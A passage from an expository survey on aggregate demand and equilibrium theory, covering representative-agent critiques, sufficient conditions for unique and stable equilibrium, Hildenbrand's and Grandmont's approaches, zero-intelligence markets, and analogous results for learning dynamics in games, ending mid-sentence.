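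Robert Solow, known for his model of economic growth, used the theorem against the representative agent. In *The State of Macroeconomics* (2008), he replied to V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, who had written that macroeconomics was now firmly grounded in economic theory. In the models they meant, a single immortal consumer, who is also the worker and the owner of the firms, plans for an infinite future. Solow pointed out that general equilibrium theory imposes only the three basic properties on total excess demand. Economists may add other restrictions but must justify them separately. He compared Chari and Kehoe's claim to that of a man who eats only carrots and explains that he is a vegetarian, although vegetarianism doesn't require giving up other vegetables.

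Lucas and Sargent thought that economists need further assumptions to make predictions, and Solow thought that the general theory gives no special support to the assumption of a single consumer. Both views follow if the theory allows almost any aggregate behaviour. Economists then have to use evidence to choose between assumptions, and Solow found the evidence for one-consumer models weak. Economists often took the numbers in these models from other studies and then checked whether the model reproduced a few features of the data, such as how much one quantity varies relative to another. Solow suspected that many quite different models could pass the same test.

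### The representative as an approximation

The best defence of the representative agent is that it may approximate aggregate behaviour well enough for some purposes. Gorman's condition need not hold exactly if most of the money in an economy belongs to people who would respond to a little extra money in nearly the same way.

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith tested this in 1998 with a computer model of many households that differ widely in wealth. Workers in the model can lose their jobs and can't insure against it, so they save as a precaution, and they can borrow only a limited amount. In principle, a household that wants to predict future interest rates and wages has to track how wealth is distributed across the population. Krusell and Smith found that average wealth alone gave almost perfect predictions, because most households saved nearly the same fraction of an additional dollar. The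 poorest saved much less, but they owned so little that they hardly affected the total. The model economy therefore came close to satisfying Gorman's condition for saving.

Krusell and Smith's finding doesn't contradict Kirman and Koch, because Krusell and Smith chose a specific, ordinary utility function instead of fitting preferences to a target. Their model also has only one consumption good, so it leaves out most of the relative prices that create the problem in the SMD theorem. The finding also depends on how wealth is distributed. In a version of the model with more realistic inequality, more households spent most of any additional income, and total consumption followed total income more closely than a representative agent's would.

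Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante showed in 2018 how much differences between households can matter for monetary policy. In a standard model with one consumer, a cut in interest rates raises spending mainly because saving becomes less attractive. In their model, households can hold wealth in cash or in assets that are costly to sell, such as houses. Many households, including some wealthy ones, have little cash and spend most of any extra income. They hardly respond to the interest rate itself, so lower rates work mostly by increasing demand for labour, which raises earnings. The effect also depends on what the government does with the money it saves on interest payments. A one-consumer model could predict the same total rise in spending and still be wrong about why it happens and who benefits.

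Jackson and Yariv cite this paper as part of a fairly recent effort to find out which conclusions of one-consumer models still hold when consumers differ. Much of the current debate among macroeconomists is about how much detail models should include. Davide Debortoli and Jordi Galí, for example, argue that a model with just two types of household can reproduce much of the aggregate behaviour of models with many types.

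Moll raised a different difficulty in a 2025 essay. Models with many households usually assume that people have rational expectations about prices. Since prices depend on how wealth is distributed, people in such a model have to forecast the entire distribution. Moll considers this unrealistic, and it makes the models very hard to solve when large shocks hit the whole economy, as in a financial crisis. He suggests replacing the assumption with expectations taken from surveys or with rules for how people learn from experience. These alternatives would again be open to Lucas's criticism, because the way people form expectations may change with policy.

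## Conditions that make aggregate demand orderly

A population's demand can be orderly even if the population doesn't behave like a single consumer. The most useful property here is the law of demand. If every individual satisfies it at fixed incomes, so does any group of them, which isn't true of the weak axiom.

In an exchange economy incomes change with prices, so we need an assumption about endowments before we can use the law. Suppose each person owns a fixed share of everything. Let p* be an equilibrium and p some other prices with different ratios, and scale p* so that the total endowment is worth the same at both. Everyone then has the same income at p as at p*, and the law of demand, with a strict inequality, gives

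(p − p*) · (Z(p) − Z(p*)) < 0

Because Z(p*) = 0 and p · Z(p) = 0, this simplifies to p* · Z(p) > 0. Markets therefore don't clear at p, so p* is the only equilibrium. Under tâtonnement, the squared distance between p and p* changes at the rate 2(p − p*) · Z(p), which equals −2p* · Z(p). This is negative, so prices keep getting closer to equilibrium.

The remaining task is to find assumptions that imply the law of demand or can replace it. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) lists three kinds that the SMD theorem doesn't cover: numerical limits on utility functions, restrictions on how preferences and endowments are related, and restrictions on the number of goods or consumers.

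### Gross substitutes

Goods are gross substitutes if a higher price for any one of them raises excess demand for all the others. Like the law of demand, this property holds in the aggregate if it holds for every individual. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz used it to prove that tâtonnement reaches equilibrium from any starting prices.

Take any prices p that are not proportional to an equilibrium p*. Let k be the good whose price is highest relative to its equilibrium price, and scale p* until its price for good k equals pₖ. Every other price in p* is then at least as high as in p, and some are higher, so moving from p to p* raises excess demand for good k. That excess demand is zero at p*, so it must be negative at p. The most overpriced good is therefore in excess supply, and its price falls. By the same reasoning, the most underpriced good is in excess demand, and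 its price rises. The highest and lowest ratios of price to equilibrium price move closer together until all prices are in their equilibrium proportions. The argument also shows that p isn't an equilibrium, so equilibrium prices are unique up to scale.

This property fails in Scarf's economy because a consumer who wants two goods together buys less of both when the price of either rises. Toda and Walsh report that the property holds for utility functions that add up over goods, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, if relative risk aversion, γ = −xu″/u′, is at most 1 for every person and every good. Even without risk, γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

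A consumer buys each good up to the point where u′(x) = λp, where λ is her marginal utility of income. If p rises by 1 percent and λ stays the same, she buys 1/γ percent less of the good. The dividing line is 1 because she then spends less on the good if γ is below 1, which leaves more for other goods, but spends more on it if γ is above 1 and has to cut back elsewhere. γ is about 2 in many macroeconomic models, so the condition excludes a lot of ordinary cases.

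### Limits on curvature

Other conditions allow a higher γ but assume more about endowments or the number of goods. The condition in each row of the table is sufficient for a unique equilibrium when utility is additively separable across goods. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′.

| Utility functions | Endowments | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| γ is at most 1 | Any | Any number |
| γ is below 4 | Proportional | Any number |
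| Absolute risk aversion is constant but can differ between people | Any | Any number |
| People give the goods the same weights but differ in curvature | Total supply is the same for every good | Any number |
| People give the goods different weights but share the same curvature, and absolute risk aversion doesn't rise with consumption | Identical | Two |
| People give the goods different weights but share one constant γ, at most m/(m − 1) for m people | Any | Two |

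Mitjushin and Polterovich proved the result with the limit of 4 in 1978. A single consumer can break the law of demand only if she spends extra income in different proportions from the rest of her income. With additive utility, the proportions differ only to the extent that γ differs between the goods she buys, so a ceiling on γ limits how much they can differ. If γ is the same constant for all goods, her preferences are homothetic and she obeys the law however high γ is.

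The 2023 result by Andrea Loi and Stefano Matta in the last row becomes less useful as the population grows, because its limit falls from 2 for two people to 1.5 for three and 1.01 for 101.

An example from Toda and Walsh shows how easily uniqueness can fail outside these conditions. Two people each own one unit of each of two goods. One gives the first good a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9, and the other does the reverse. If utility is logarithmic, the only equilibrium is at equal prices. If log x is replaced by the quadratic function x − x²/3 and everything else stays the same, there are three equilibria. Setting total demand for the first good equal to 2 gives a cubic equation in the price ratio, with solutions at about 0.31, 1 and 3.25.

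The cause is the covariance between what people buy and how they spend extra income. When absolute risk aversion falls with consumption, someone who consumes a lot of a good also spends a lot of any extra income on it. With equal endowments she is a buyer of that good, so income effects reinforce substitution effects. Under quadratic utility, absolute risk aversion instead rises as she approaches satiation, so she spends extra income mostly on the good she consumes little of, which is the one she sells. Toda and Walsh consider quadratic utility arguably pathological because rising absolute risk aversion also implies that richer people hold less in risky assets.

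### Many goods and patient consumers

*On the Confirmation of the Law of Demand* (Mongin 2005) recounts an older reason, given by John Hicks, to expect the law of demand to hold in practice. If someone spends 5 percent of his income on sugar and its price halves, this frees only 2.5 percent of his income, which he spreads over everything he buys. The income effect on sugar is therefore tiny.

This works for a single narrow category, but when many prices change at once, the small income effects can add up. The substitution effect between any two goods also shrinks as the number of goods grows, so it isn't obvious which effect dominates. Wang proves that substitution dominates in certain economies where people trade a good for delivery at many dates.

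In these economies, everyone weights consumption n dates from now by βⁿ, with the same β between 0 and 1. Wang defines the effective number of goods as β + β² + … + βᴺ, where N is the number of future dates. If β is 0.96, fifty future dates count as about 21 goods, and no number of dates can count as more than 24. The effective number can become large only if there are many dates and β is close to 1, meaning that people are patient.

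Wang makes three kinds of assumption:

- Utility is smooth, with marginal utility that falls as consumption rises and is infinite at zero. γ and the differences in taste between dates stay within fixed limits.
- Supply per person at each date also stays within fixed limits, and nobody's wealth lies mostly in a few dates.
- As the effective number of goods grows, people's ways of spending extra income stop lining up with one another.

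Wang makes the last assumption precise by measuring by what proportion each person's marginal spending on each date deviates from the population average. He then compares these deviations for every pair of people. The assumption requires the average strength of their alignment, whether positive or negative, to approach zero. This happens if tastes differ on only a few goods or in enough unrelated ways.

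Under these assumptions, every equilibrium attracts nearby prices once the effective number of goods exceeds some threshold. Each equilibrium then counts as +1 in the sum that Dierker showed to be 1, so there can be only one equilibrium. The threshold exists because total substitution grows in proportion to the effective number of goods, while income effects grow more slowly as long as people's spending patterns don't line up. Total substitution grows because the number of pairs of goods rises faster than the substitution within each pair shrinks.

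The economy with odd and even dates, where income effects do not shrink relative to substitution effects, shows why Wang needs the last assumption. The deviations there follow a single pattern and its opposite, so the alignment never disappears. Wang's method of proof therefore fails in this economy, but the equilibrium is still unique and stable because utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), which makes the goods gross substitutes.

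Wang also constructs economies with γ above 4, where the goods aren't gross substitutes and the classical limit on curvature fails. Tastes in these economies are diverse enough for his theorem to apply, so it covers cases that the two classical conditions exclude. But the theorem gives no figure for the threshold, so we can't tell whether 24 effective goods would be enough. In general, the assumption about spending patterns also concerns behaviour in equilibrium, so an economist would have to work out that behaviour before checking the assumption.

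### The distribution of income

The conditions so far restrict what individuals want, which is hard to observe. In *On the "Law of Demand"* (1983), Werner Hildenbrand instead restricted how many people have each income. He assumed that everyone has the same demand function f(p, w), which satisfies the weak axiom, and that higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. He also assumed that incomes range from zero upwards and don't depend on prices.

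Let ρ(w) be the density of people with income w, and let W be the highest income. Average demand is

F(p) = ∫ f(p, w) ρ(w) dw

As in the Slutsky equation for excess demand, a small price change v affects average demand through substitution and income. Substitution has the right sign for each person, so it also has the right sign on average. The income effect, which enters with a minus sign, is

∫ (v · ∂f/∂w)(v · f) ρ dw = ½ ∫ ∂/∂w (v · f)² ρ dw

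This is just the rule for differentiating a square. In terms of matrices, the symmetric part of the income effect is half the derivative of f fᵀ with respect to income. Integrating by parts gives

½ (v · f(p, W))² ρ(W) − ½ ∫ (v · f)² ρ′ dw

The lowest income contributes no term because someone with no money buys nothing. The first term can't be negative. Neither can the second, because ρ′ is never positive. So the income effect reinforces the substitution effect, and average demand obeys the law of demand.

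Suppose bread consumption rises from zero to four loaves as income goes from 0 to 10, then falls to one loaf as income goes from 10 to 20. People with incomes above 10 buy less bread as they get richer, so their income effects work against the law of demand. But consumption has to rise before it can fall. If incomes are evenly spread from 0 to 20, the lower half contributes ½ × 16/20 = 0.4 to the average income effect and the upper half contributes ½ × (1 − 16)/20 = −0.375, so the total is positive. It would be negative if nobody had an income below 10.

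Hildenbrand's population can therefore obey the law of demand even if its members don't. This seems to contradict Kirman and Koch, who could generate any total demand from people with identical preferences. Kirman explains that their construction could reproduce Hildenbrand's income distribution only if average income became infinite.

The population can also consist of several groups, each with its own demand function. If the density of incomes within each group is non-increasing, each group obeys the law of demand, and so does total demand.

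Real income distributions don't have this shape, because few people have almost no income, more have moderate incomes and fewer have high incomes. Later work relaxed the assumption. Marhuenda (1995), in *Distribution of Income and Aggregation of Demand*, proved the law of demand for some densities that first rise and then fall. Quah (2000), in *The Monotonicity of Individual and Market Demand*, extended Hildenbrand's result using conditions on people's indirect utility.

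Another approach limits how sharply demand bends as income grows. Grodal (1992), in *On Distributional Assumptions in Demand Theory*, describes her work with Hildenbrand on demand that is a polynomial in income. For a log-normal income distribution, a common approximation to real ones, the income effects have the right sign if incomes are unequal enough. The standard deviation of income must be at least 0.36 times the average for polynomials of degree two, 0.50 times for degree three and 0.59 times for degree four. Grodal puts the typical ratio in real data at about 0.7. In British survey data for 1969 to 1983, the corresponding test succeeded up to degree four, but at degree seven some small effects had the wrong sign.

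### A test on household budgets

Hildenbrand later replaced his assumptions with one that could be tested with survey data. In *On the Empirical Evidence of Microeconomic Demand Theory* (1993), he concedes that the data contradict both parts of his earlier theorem, since households with the same income buy different things and income densities rise at low incomes. He developed the new assumption at length in his 1994 book *Market Demand*.

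The new assumption, Hildenbrand's hypothesis of increasing spread, is that richer households' purchases are more spread out. Let v be any list of price changes and y a household's purchases. For every v, the average of (v · y)² among households with the same income should tend to rise with income. This means that its rate of increase, averaged over the income distribution, is positive. Hildenbrand writes these average rates as a matrix M, and the hypothesis holds if M's smallest eigenvalue is positive.

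This connects to the earlier proof because ½ ∂/∂w (v · f)² is each household's income effect, so M would be twice the average income effect if we could observe the same households getting richer. A survey shows each household at only one income, so Hildenbrand also assumes metonymy, which lets him use slightly richer households to infer how the present ones would change with more money. This assumption could be wrong if richer households have different tastes.

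Härdle, Hildenbrand and Jerison (1991), in *Empirical evidence on the law of demand*, first estimated average income effects in this way from British surveys and found that they had the right sign. Hildenbrand's 1993 paper covers annual British surveys from 1968 to 1984, with nine categories of goods, and French surveys for 1979, 1984 and 1989, with fourteen. The table gives the highest and lowest British results and two French ones.

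| Survey | Households | Smallest eigenvalue | Confidence bounds | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1975 | 7,139 | 23.4 | 13.2 to 32.7 | 2,203 |
| Britain 1983 | 6,915 | 4.9 | 1.8 to 8.7 | 2,106 |
| France 1979 | 9,052 | 1.23 | 0.99 to 1.62 | 2,107 |
| France 1989 | 8,458 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 2,418 |

The lower confidence bound is positive in all twenty surveys, which strongly supports the hypothesis. Still, the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 1 percent of the largest in the British data and less than a tenth of a percent in the French data, so the income effects barely help for some combinations of price changes. The categories are also broad, and treating "food" as one good requires relative prices within it to stay constant.

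Mongin thinks this may have been the first rigorous test of the law of demand. But the test concerns demand at fixed incomes, so showing that equilibrium is unique and stable still requires an assumption about endowments, such as the fixed shares at the start of this section.

Utility maximization contributes only the sign of the average substitution effect. In his 1992 paper *Market Demand*, Hildenbrand argues that the law of demand comes mainly from differences between households and that rationality plays a minor role.

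### Spreading out tastes

Differences in taste can also make aggregate demand orderly. In *Transformations of the commodity space, behavioral heterogeneity, and the aggregation problem* (1992), Grandmont starts with any demand function and creates a population from it by varying the units in which each person measures the goods. If one person treats an apple as another treats two apples, their demand functions have the same shape but respond at different prices. If the original consumer maximizes utility, so does everyone else in the population.

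To see how this works for one price, let s(q) be the share of income that the original consumer spends on apples when the logarithm of their price is q. Another person's share is s(q + a), where a depends on that person's units. If a has density g in the population, the average share is

S(q) = ∫ s(q + a) g(a) da = ∫ s(b) g(b − q) db

After the change of variable, the price appears only in g, so the derivative of S is −∫ s(b) g′(b − q) db. Because s lies between 0 and 1, the absolute value of this derivative is at most ∫ |g′|. If tastes are widely spread, g is flat and the average share hardly responds to the price, even if s itself jumps.

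When average budget shares are nearly constant, total demand resembles that of Cobb–Douglas consumers. Grandmont uses this to show that, if tastes are dispersed enough, total demand satisfies gross substitutes and the weak axiom, and equilibrium is unique and stable.

For example, suppose each person buys only apples if an apple costs less than t pears, and only pears otherwise. If t is evenly spread across people on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, a 10 percent rise in the price of apples makes only about 2 percent of people switch, as long as the relative price stays in that range. Total demand therefore changes smoothly with the price, even though each person's demand jumps.

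Kurt Hildenbrand (1998), in *On J.M. Grandmont's Modelling of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, objected that this construction builds in the result, because the demand functions become more alike as the parameters spread out. The apple and pear example illustrates this. If t ranges from 0.001 to 1,000, only a tenth of the population would ever switch as the price of an apple varies between half a pear and two pears. Everyone else spends a constant share of income on apples, either all or nothing. Total demand is then insensitive to prices mainly because most individuals' demand is insensitive to them.

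Quah replied that the claim is not always true and that Grandmont's model does describe varied demand in a reasonable sense. Giraud and Maret (2002), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Large Economies*, constructed a population whose average budget shares are exactly constant because its members' responses to prices offset one another. In a simple case, a person's budget share for apples might swing between 30 and 70 percent in a regular wave as the logarithm of the price ratio rises, which is consistent with utility maximization. Changing her units shifts the wave without flattening it. If the waves in a population are evenly staggered, their rises and falls cancel out.

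So the objection depends on the initial demand function. It seems right in the apple and pear case, because demand stops changing once prices are far enough from the threshold. Also, nobody can directly observe the distribution of these changes of units, which, as Grodal points out, makes Grandmont's assumption harder to test than Hildenbrand's.

Grandmont's result alone doesn't establish what happens if tastes and endowments are related. *The Law of Demand when Income Is Price Dependent* (Quah, 1997) shows that as tastes become more dispersed, the graph of a population's average purchases against income gets closer to a straight line. If tastes are also independent of endowments, aggregate excess demand obeys the law of demand, and the equilibrium is unique and stable.

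Carla and Dan's economy lacked this independence. Suppose instead that two people have Carla's tastes and two have Dan's, and that in each pair one person owns ten apples and the other owns ten pears. A higher apple price still moves money from pear owners to apple owners, but both groups contain the same mix of tastes, so they would spend it the same way. When the price of apples doubles, total demand for apples falls from 20 to 19.5, whereas it rose when Carla owned all the apples.

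### Order without rationality

Kirman points out that Grandmont's argument doesn't require people to maximize utility, only to stay within their budgets. Gary Becker made a similar point in 1962, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. He imagined shoppers who choose at random among the bundles that use up their income.

With two goods, these bundles form a line from (w/p₁, 0) to (0, w/p₂). If a shopper is equally likely to choose any point on it, her purchases of the first good are uniformly distributed between 0 and w/p₁. On average she buys

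x₁ = w/(2p₁), x₂ = w/(2p₂)

This is exactly the demand of a Cobb–Douglas consumer who spends half of her income on each good. It slopes downwards and satisfies the weak axiom, although the shoppers have no preferences. In a large exchange economy of such shoppers, the price ratio that clears both markets is the inverse of the ratio of total supplies, and tâtonnement reaches it.

Individual shoppers are much less consistent. Suppose each has an income of 4 and shops once at prices (2, 1) and once at (1, 2). Each time, there is a one in three chance that she picks a bundle she could also have afforded at the other prices. About one shopper in nine does so both times, which violates the weak axiom. Average purchases move from (1, 2) to (2, 1), as a sensible consumer's would. In a group of 100, average purchases of either good typically differ from these figures by about 6 percent, and in a group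 of 10,000 by about 0.6 percent.

Becker concluded that downward-sloping market demand is no evidence that households are rational, because a higher price shrinks what people can buy however they make their choices. But his calculation also assumes that the average share of income spent on each good doesn't depend on prices. If shoppers with income w took high prices as a sign of quality and on average spent a share p₁²/(p₁² + p₂²) on the first good, they would buy 0.4w units of it at prices (0.5, 1) and 0.5w units at prices (1, 1). Demand would then rise with the price even though everyone stayed within budget.

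In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested random behaviour in an actual market mechanism. Computer programs acted as six buyers and six sellers trading one good in a double auction. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. The programs made random offers between 1 and 200, had no memory and were not designed to seek profit. In one version, they could trade at a loss. In another, buyers could not bid above a unit's value and sellers could not ask below its cost. Gode and Sunder also ran the same markets with business students.

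They measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest possible gain. Across five markets, it ranged from about 49 to 90 percent for programs that could trade at a loss, from 97 to nearly 100 percent for programs that couldn't, and from 90 to 100 percent for the students. Banning losses therefore accounted for most of the efficiency that one might have credited to intelligence.

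The reason is that under this ban every trade produces a gain or breaks even. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs also have the widest range of acceptable offers, so they tend to trade early. That leaves traders whose values and costs are closer together, so later prices move towards equilibrium even though no program learns. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that average prices can stay far from equilibrium if the supply and demand curves have very different shapes, so a market can be efficient without trading at the predicted price.

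These markets also have no income effects, which are the main cause of disorderly aggregate demand in the SMD theorem. This is because there is one good, and a trader's values don't change when prices make her richer or poorer.

Mandel (2012), in *Dynamic complexity and the general equilibrium model*, goes further by simulating whole economies of firms and households that follow simple rules. Firms occasionally copy the cheapest production method they see among their peers, and households copy the spending pattern that gives the most utility. In his simulations with a single good, output grows in the long run as equilibrium theory predicts, with fluctuations like business cycles. Mandel finds that this result requires some form of collective optimization, which the copying provides. His general model allows many goods, but all households share one utility function, and each divides its spending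 among goods in proportions that don't depend on its income. As these households copy one another, they come close to satisfying Gorman's condition, so redistributing income among them would have little effect on total demand.

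## Similar results for games and learning agents

The consumers in the SMD theorem respond to prices but not to one another. In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Players who know that the others are rational can reason about what they will choose, so one might expect rationality to restrict group behaviour more in a game than in a market.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Kate and Leo each show heads or tails. Kate wins 1 from Leo if the coins match, and Leo wins 1 from Kate if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Strategies can be mixed, meaning a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In the only equilibrium here, each player shows heads with probability one half.

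Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, worked out how far knowledge of each other's rationality lets players rule out strategies that are never best responses. In some games this reasoning leaves a single outcome, but in matching pennies it rules out nothing, since heads and tails are each the best response to one of the opponent's choices.

### How much behaviour an equilibrium can explain

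Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, showed that almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium when players are uncertain about one another. Suppose players assign positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, and each player uses a nondominated strategy, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some. Then some increasing transformation of each player's utility function makes these strategies an equilibrium. Such a transformation keeps the order in which a player ranks outcomes but can change how much better one is than another.

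Suppose Kate is thinking of opening a shop next to Leo's. Her payoff from opening is 1 if he is financially weak and −1 if he is strong, and the probability that he is strong is 10 percent. Opening is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so staying out for a payoff of 0 looks like a mistake. But if her payoff when he is strong is −10 instead of −1, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, and opening is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, so staying out is her best choice.

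Like Debreu, Ledyard chooses utility functions to suit the behaviour. But Debreu also chooses the rankings, while Ledyard keeps them fixed and relies on players' uncertainty about what others will do. If Kate knew what Leo would do, no increasing transformation of her utility function could make her choose an outcome that she ranks lower.

More observations would also limit the possible explanations. If Kate opened when the risk was 10 percent and stayed out when it was 5 percent, no utility function with this ranking could explain both choices. Brown and Matzkin's test of general equilibrium theory also requires fixed preferences to explain every observation. Zambrano likewise finds in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that the predictions of utility maximization depend critically on what an analyst knows about the decision.

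### The shapes of equilibrium sets

A game can have a complicated set of equilibria even if we know all the payoffs. An equilibrium is totally mixed if every player uses all their strategies with positive probability. Each player must then be indifferent between their strategies, since otherwise they would drop the worse ones. Expected payoffs are sums of products of the other players' probabilities, so indifference gives a system of polynomial equations, and we can get any coefficients by choosing suitable payoffs.

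In the following game, three players each choose A or B, and pᵢ is the probability that player i chooses A. The construction is from Datta's *Universality of Nash Equilibria*, with numbers added here.

| Player | Gain from choosing A instead of B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/16, minus 1 if player 2 chooses A and player 3 chooses B | 3/16 − p₂(1 − p₃) |
| 2 | 1 if player 3 chooses A, minus 1 if player 1 does | p₃ − p₁ |
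| 3 | 1 if player 2 chooses A, minus 1 if player 1 does | p₂ − p₁ |

When the average gains are zero, all three players have the same probability p, where p² − p + 3/16 = 0, so p is 1/4 or 3/4. Each player's probability enters a payoff only once, but a square can appear because the probabilities of players 2 and 3 match player 1's. With more players or strategies, the equations can have higher powers and more unknowns.

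Datta proved that any set defined by polynomial equations is equivalent to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some three-player game, and also of some game in which every player has two strategies. "Equivalent" allows continuous distortion and extra dimensions that thicken the set. The equilibria can therefore form a circle, the surface of a doughnut or a much more complicated shape.

Datta's theorem resembles Mas-Colell's theorem that almost any closed set of relative prices can be the set of an economy's equilibrium prices. Datta's gives less control, since it covers only totally mixed equilibria and may distort the set. In both cases the complicated sets are exceptional. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost all payoffs give a finite, odd number of equilibria, much as Debreu and Dierker had found for markets. *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) studies the exceptional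 games. Datta notes that such games can arise naturally when each player interacts with only a few others, because many payoffs then don't depend on what most players do.

### A learning rule that cycles

Kate and Leo play matching pennies repeatedly. Each player keeps one running total of what heads would have earned so far and another for tails, and plays each side with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. In continuous time, the probability of a choice grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. This rule is called replicator dynamics. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, describe it as the continuous version of a standard learning algorithm and as a basic model of biological competition.

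Let x be the probability that Kate shows heads and y the probability that Leo does. Heads earns Kate 2y − 1 on average, and tails earns her 1 − 2y. Leo's payoffs are the negatives of hers, so

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Now consider the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). Its proportional rate of change is

2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) − 2(1 − 2y)(2x − 1) = 0

so the product never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else, which means that play can't converge to the equilibrium from any other starting point. If x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 at the start, the product is 0.04. Leo responds to Kate's frequent heads by showing more tails, and play passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to (0.8, 0.5). Prices circle for a similar reason in Scarf's economy.

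The values of x and y cycle, but each averages exactly 1/2 over a full cycle. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1) and returns to its starting value after each cycle, so the average of 2y − 1 is zero and the average of y is 1/2. The same argument applies to x.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no learning rule meeting three conditions converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. The rule must be uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment can depend on everybody's current strategies and on her own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. It must also be smooth, and small deviations from equilibrium must die out at an exponential rate. The result holds whether or not the adjustments are rational.

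One of their proofs uses three players who each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds with B earns 1, and player i earns aᵢ, a number close to 1, for succeeding with A. Player 3 is indifferent between A and B only if player 1 chooses A with probability a₃/(a₃ + 1). Player 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule can't use.

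If every aᵢ is 1, all the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2. Suppose player 1 is at 0.51 and the others are at 1/2. In a game with a₃ ≈ 1.04, these probabilities would be the equilibrium, so player 1 would have to stay there. Her own payoffs and everyone's strategies are the same in both games, so she must stay at 0.51 in the original game too.

Therefore, if only one player deviates from the equilibrium, that player does not correct the deviation. Each diagonal entry in the matrix of rates of change at the equilibrium describes this correction for one player, so all three entries are zero and the eigenvalues sum to zero. The eigenvalues therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as stability requires.

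Hart and Mas-Colell compare their theorem to Saari and Simon's work on price adjustment. It is closer to that work than to the SMD theorem because it implies only that players lack information they would need, not that behaviour can follow any pattern. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they show that random experimentation and some memory of past play can make up for this, so uncoupled rules can succeed. If a game has an equilibrium without mixing, remembering two periods is enough.

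### Games built to produce a given motion

Andrade and colleagues proved the result on learning that most resembles the SMD theorem. For any smooth law of motion on a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions, any error ε and any length of time T, there is a payoff matrix for which replicator dynamics on part of the strategy space, after a smooth change of coordinates, stays within ε of that motion until time T.

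The construction begins by approximating the law of motion with polynomials, as Sonnenschein did for excess demand. It then treats each product of variables in the polynomials as a variable of its own. If z = x²y, the proportional growth rate of z is twice that of x plus that of y. So if the growth rates of x and y are linear in the products, the growth rates of the products are too. Ecologists use equations of this form for competing species, where each species' growth rate depends linearly on the numbers of the others. Adding one more variable and dividing everything by the total turns these numbers into shares, which follow replicator dynamics with the coefficients of the equations as payoffs.

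Andrade and colleagues apply this to the Lorenz system, a famous example of chaos with three variables, and obtain a game with 11 strategies. They don't need the approximation step here, so the game reproduces the system exactly.

Both theorems start from a target and work backwards to individuals who produce it. Debreu's match is exact and needs only as many consumers as goods. In the learning theorem, the match may be approximate, lasts for a limited time and often needs many more strategies than the target has variables. The theorem also assumes that the two players have the same payoff matrix and start with the same probabilities. Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a general algorithm for learning among several agents. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which concerns one learning rule, and a different rule might converge in the games they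 build.

### Whether any rule could always reach equilibrium

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, find an obstacle even when rules can use every player's payoffs. They study a game in which two players have three strategies each and the equilibria form a six-sided loop. They show that no continuous rule for this game lets play return to every equilibrium and to no other point when arbitrarily small errors can push it along.

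Such a rule would shrink the whole space of strategies onto the loop. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, just as you cannot shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it. So some starting points never lead to the loop.

Their informal summary, that in some games all dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, is stronger than this. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a rule can always reach an equilibrium by picking one in advance and moving straight towards it. Such a rule fails the stricter test in the six-sided game, but play still ends at an equilibrium.

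Milionis and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy. They show that the stricter test fails for a range of similar games, so the failure doesn't depend on an exact coincidence of payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their method works for ε up to about 0.09. As with exact equilibria, the test requires play to be able to return to every approximate equilibrium, so the result doesn't exclude a rule that always reaches one of them.

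To move straight towards an equilibrium, players must compute its direction, which is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself. Biggar and colleagues prove that one can search a given line for equilibria in polynomial time, so players who could easily compute the direction could also easily find the equilibrium by searching along it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, like finding the equilibrium of a market with fixed-proportion consumers.

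They conjecture that, similarly, any rule that always converges to an equilibrium can have easy steps only if all PPAD problems are solvable in polynomial time. The conjecture is hard to prove because convergence could take exponentially many steps, in which case easy steps wouldn't provide a fast way to find equilibria. As partial support, they show that if such a rule had both easy steps and an easily computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller.

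### What learning does guarantee

Many learning rules, including replicator dynamics, guarantee a weaker property than convergence in every game. They make a player's regret vanish over time, whatever the other players do. Regret is how much more she would have earned per round, on average, if she had stuck to the best single choice throughout.

Suppose that after T rounds nobody's regret exceeds ε. For every player i and every fixed choice a,

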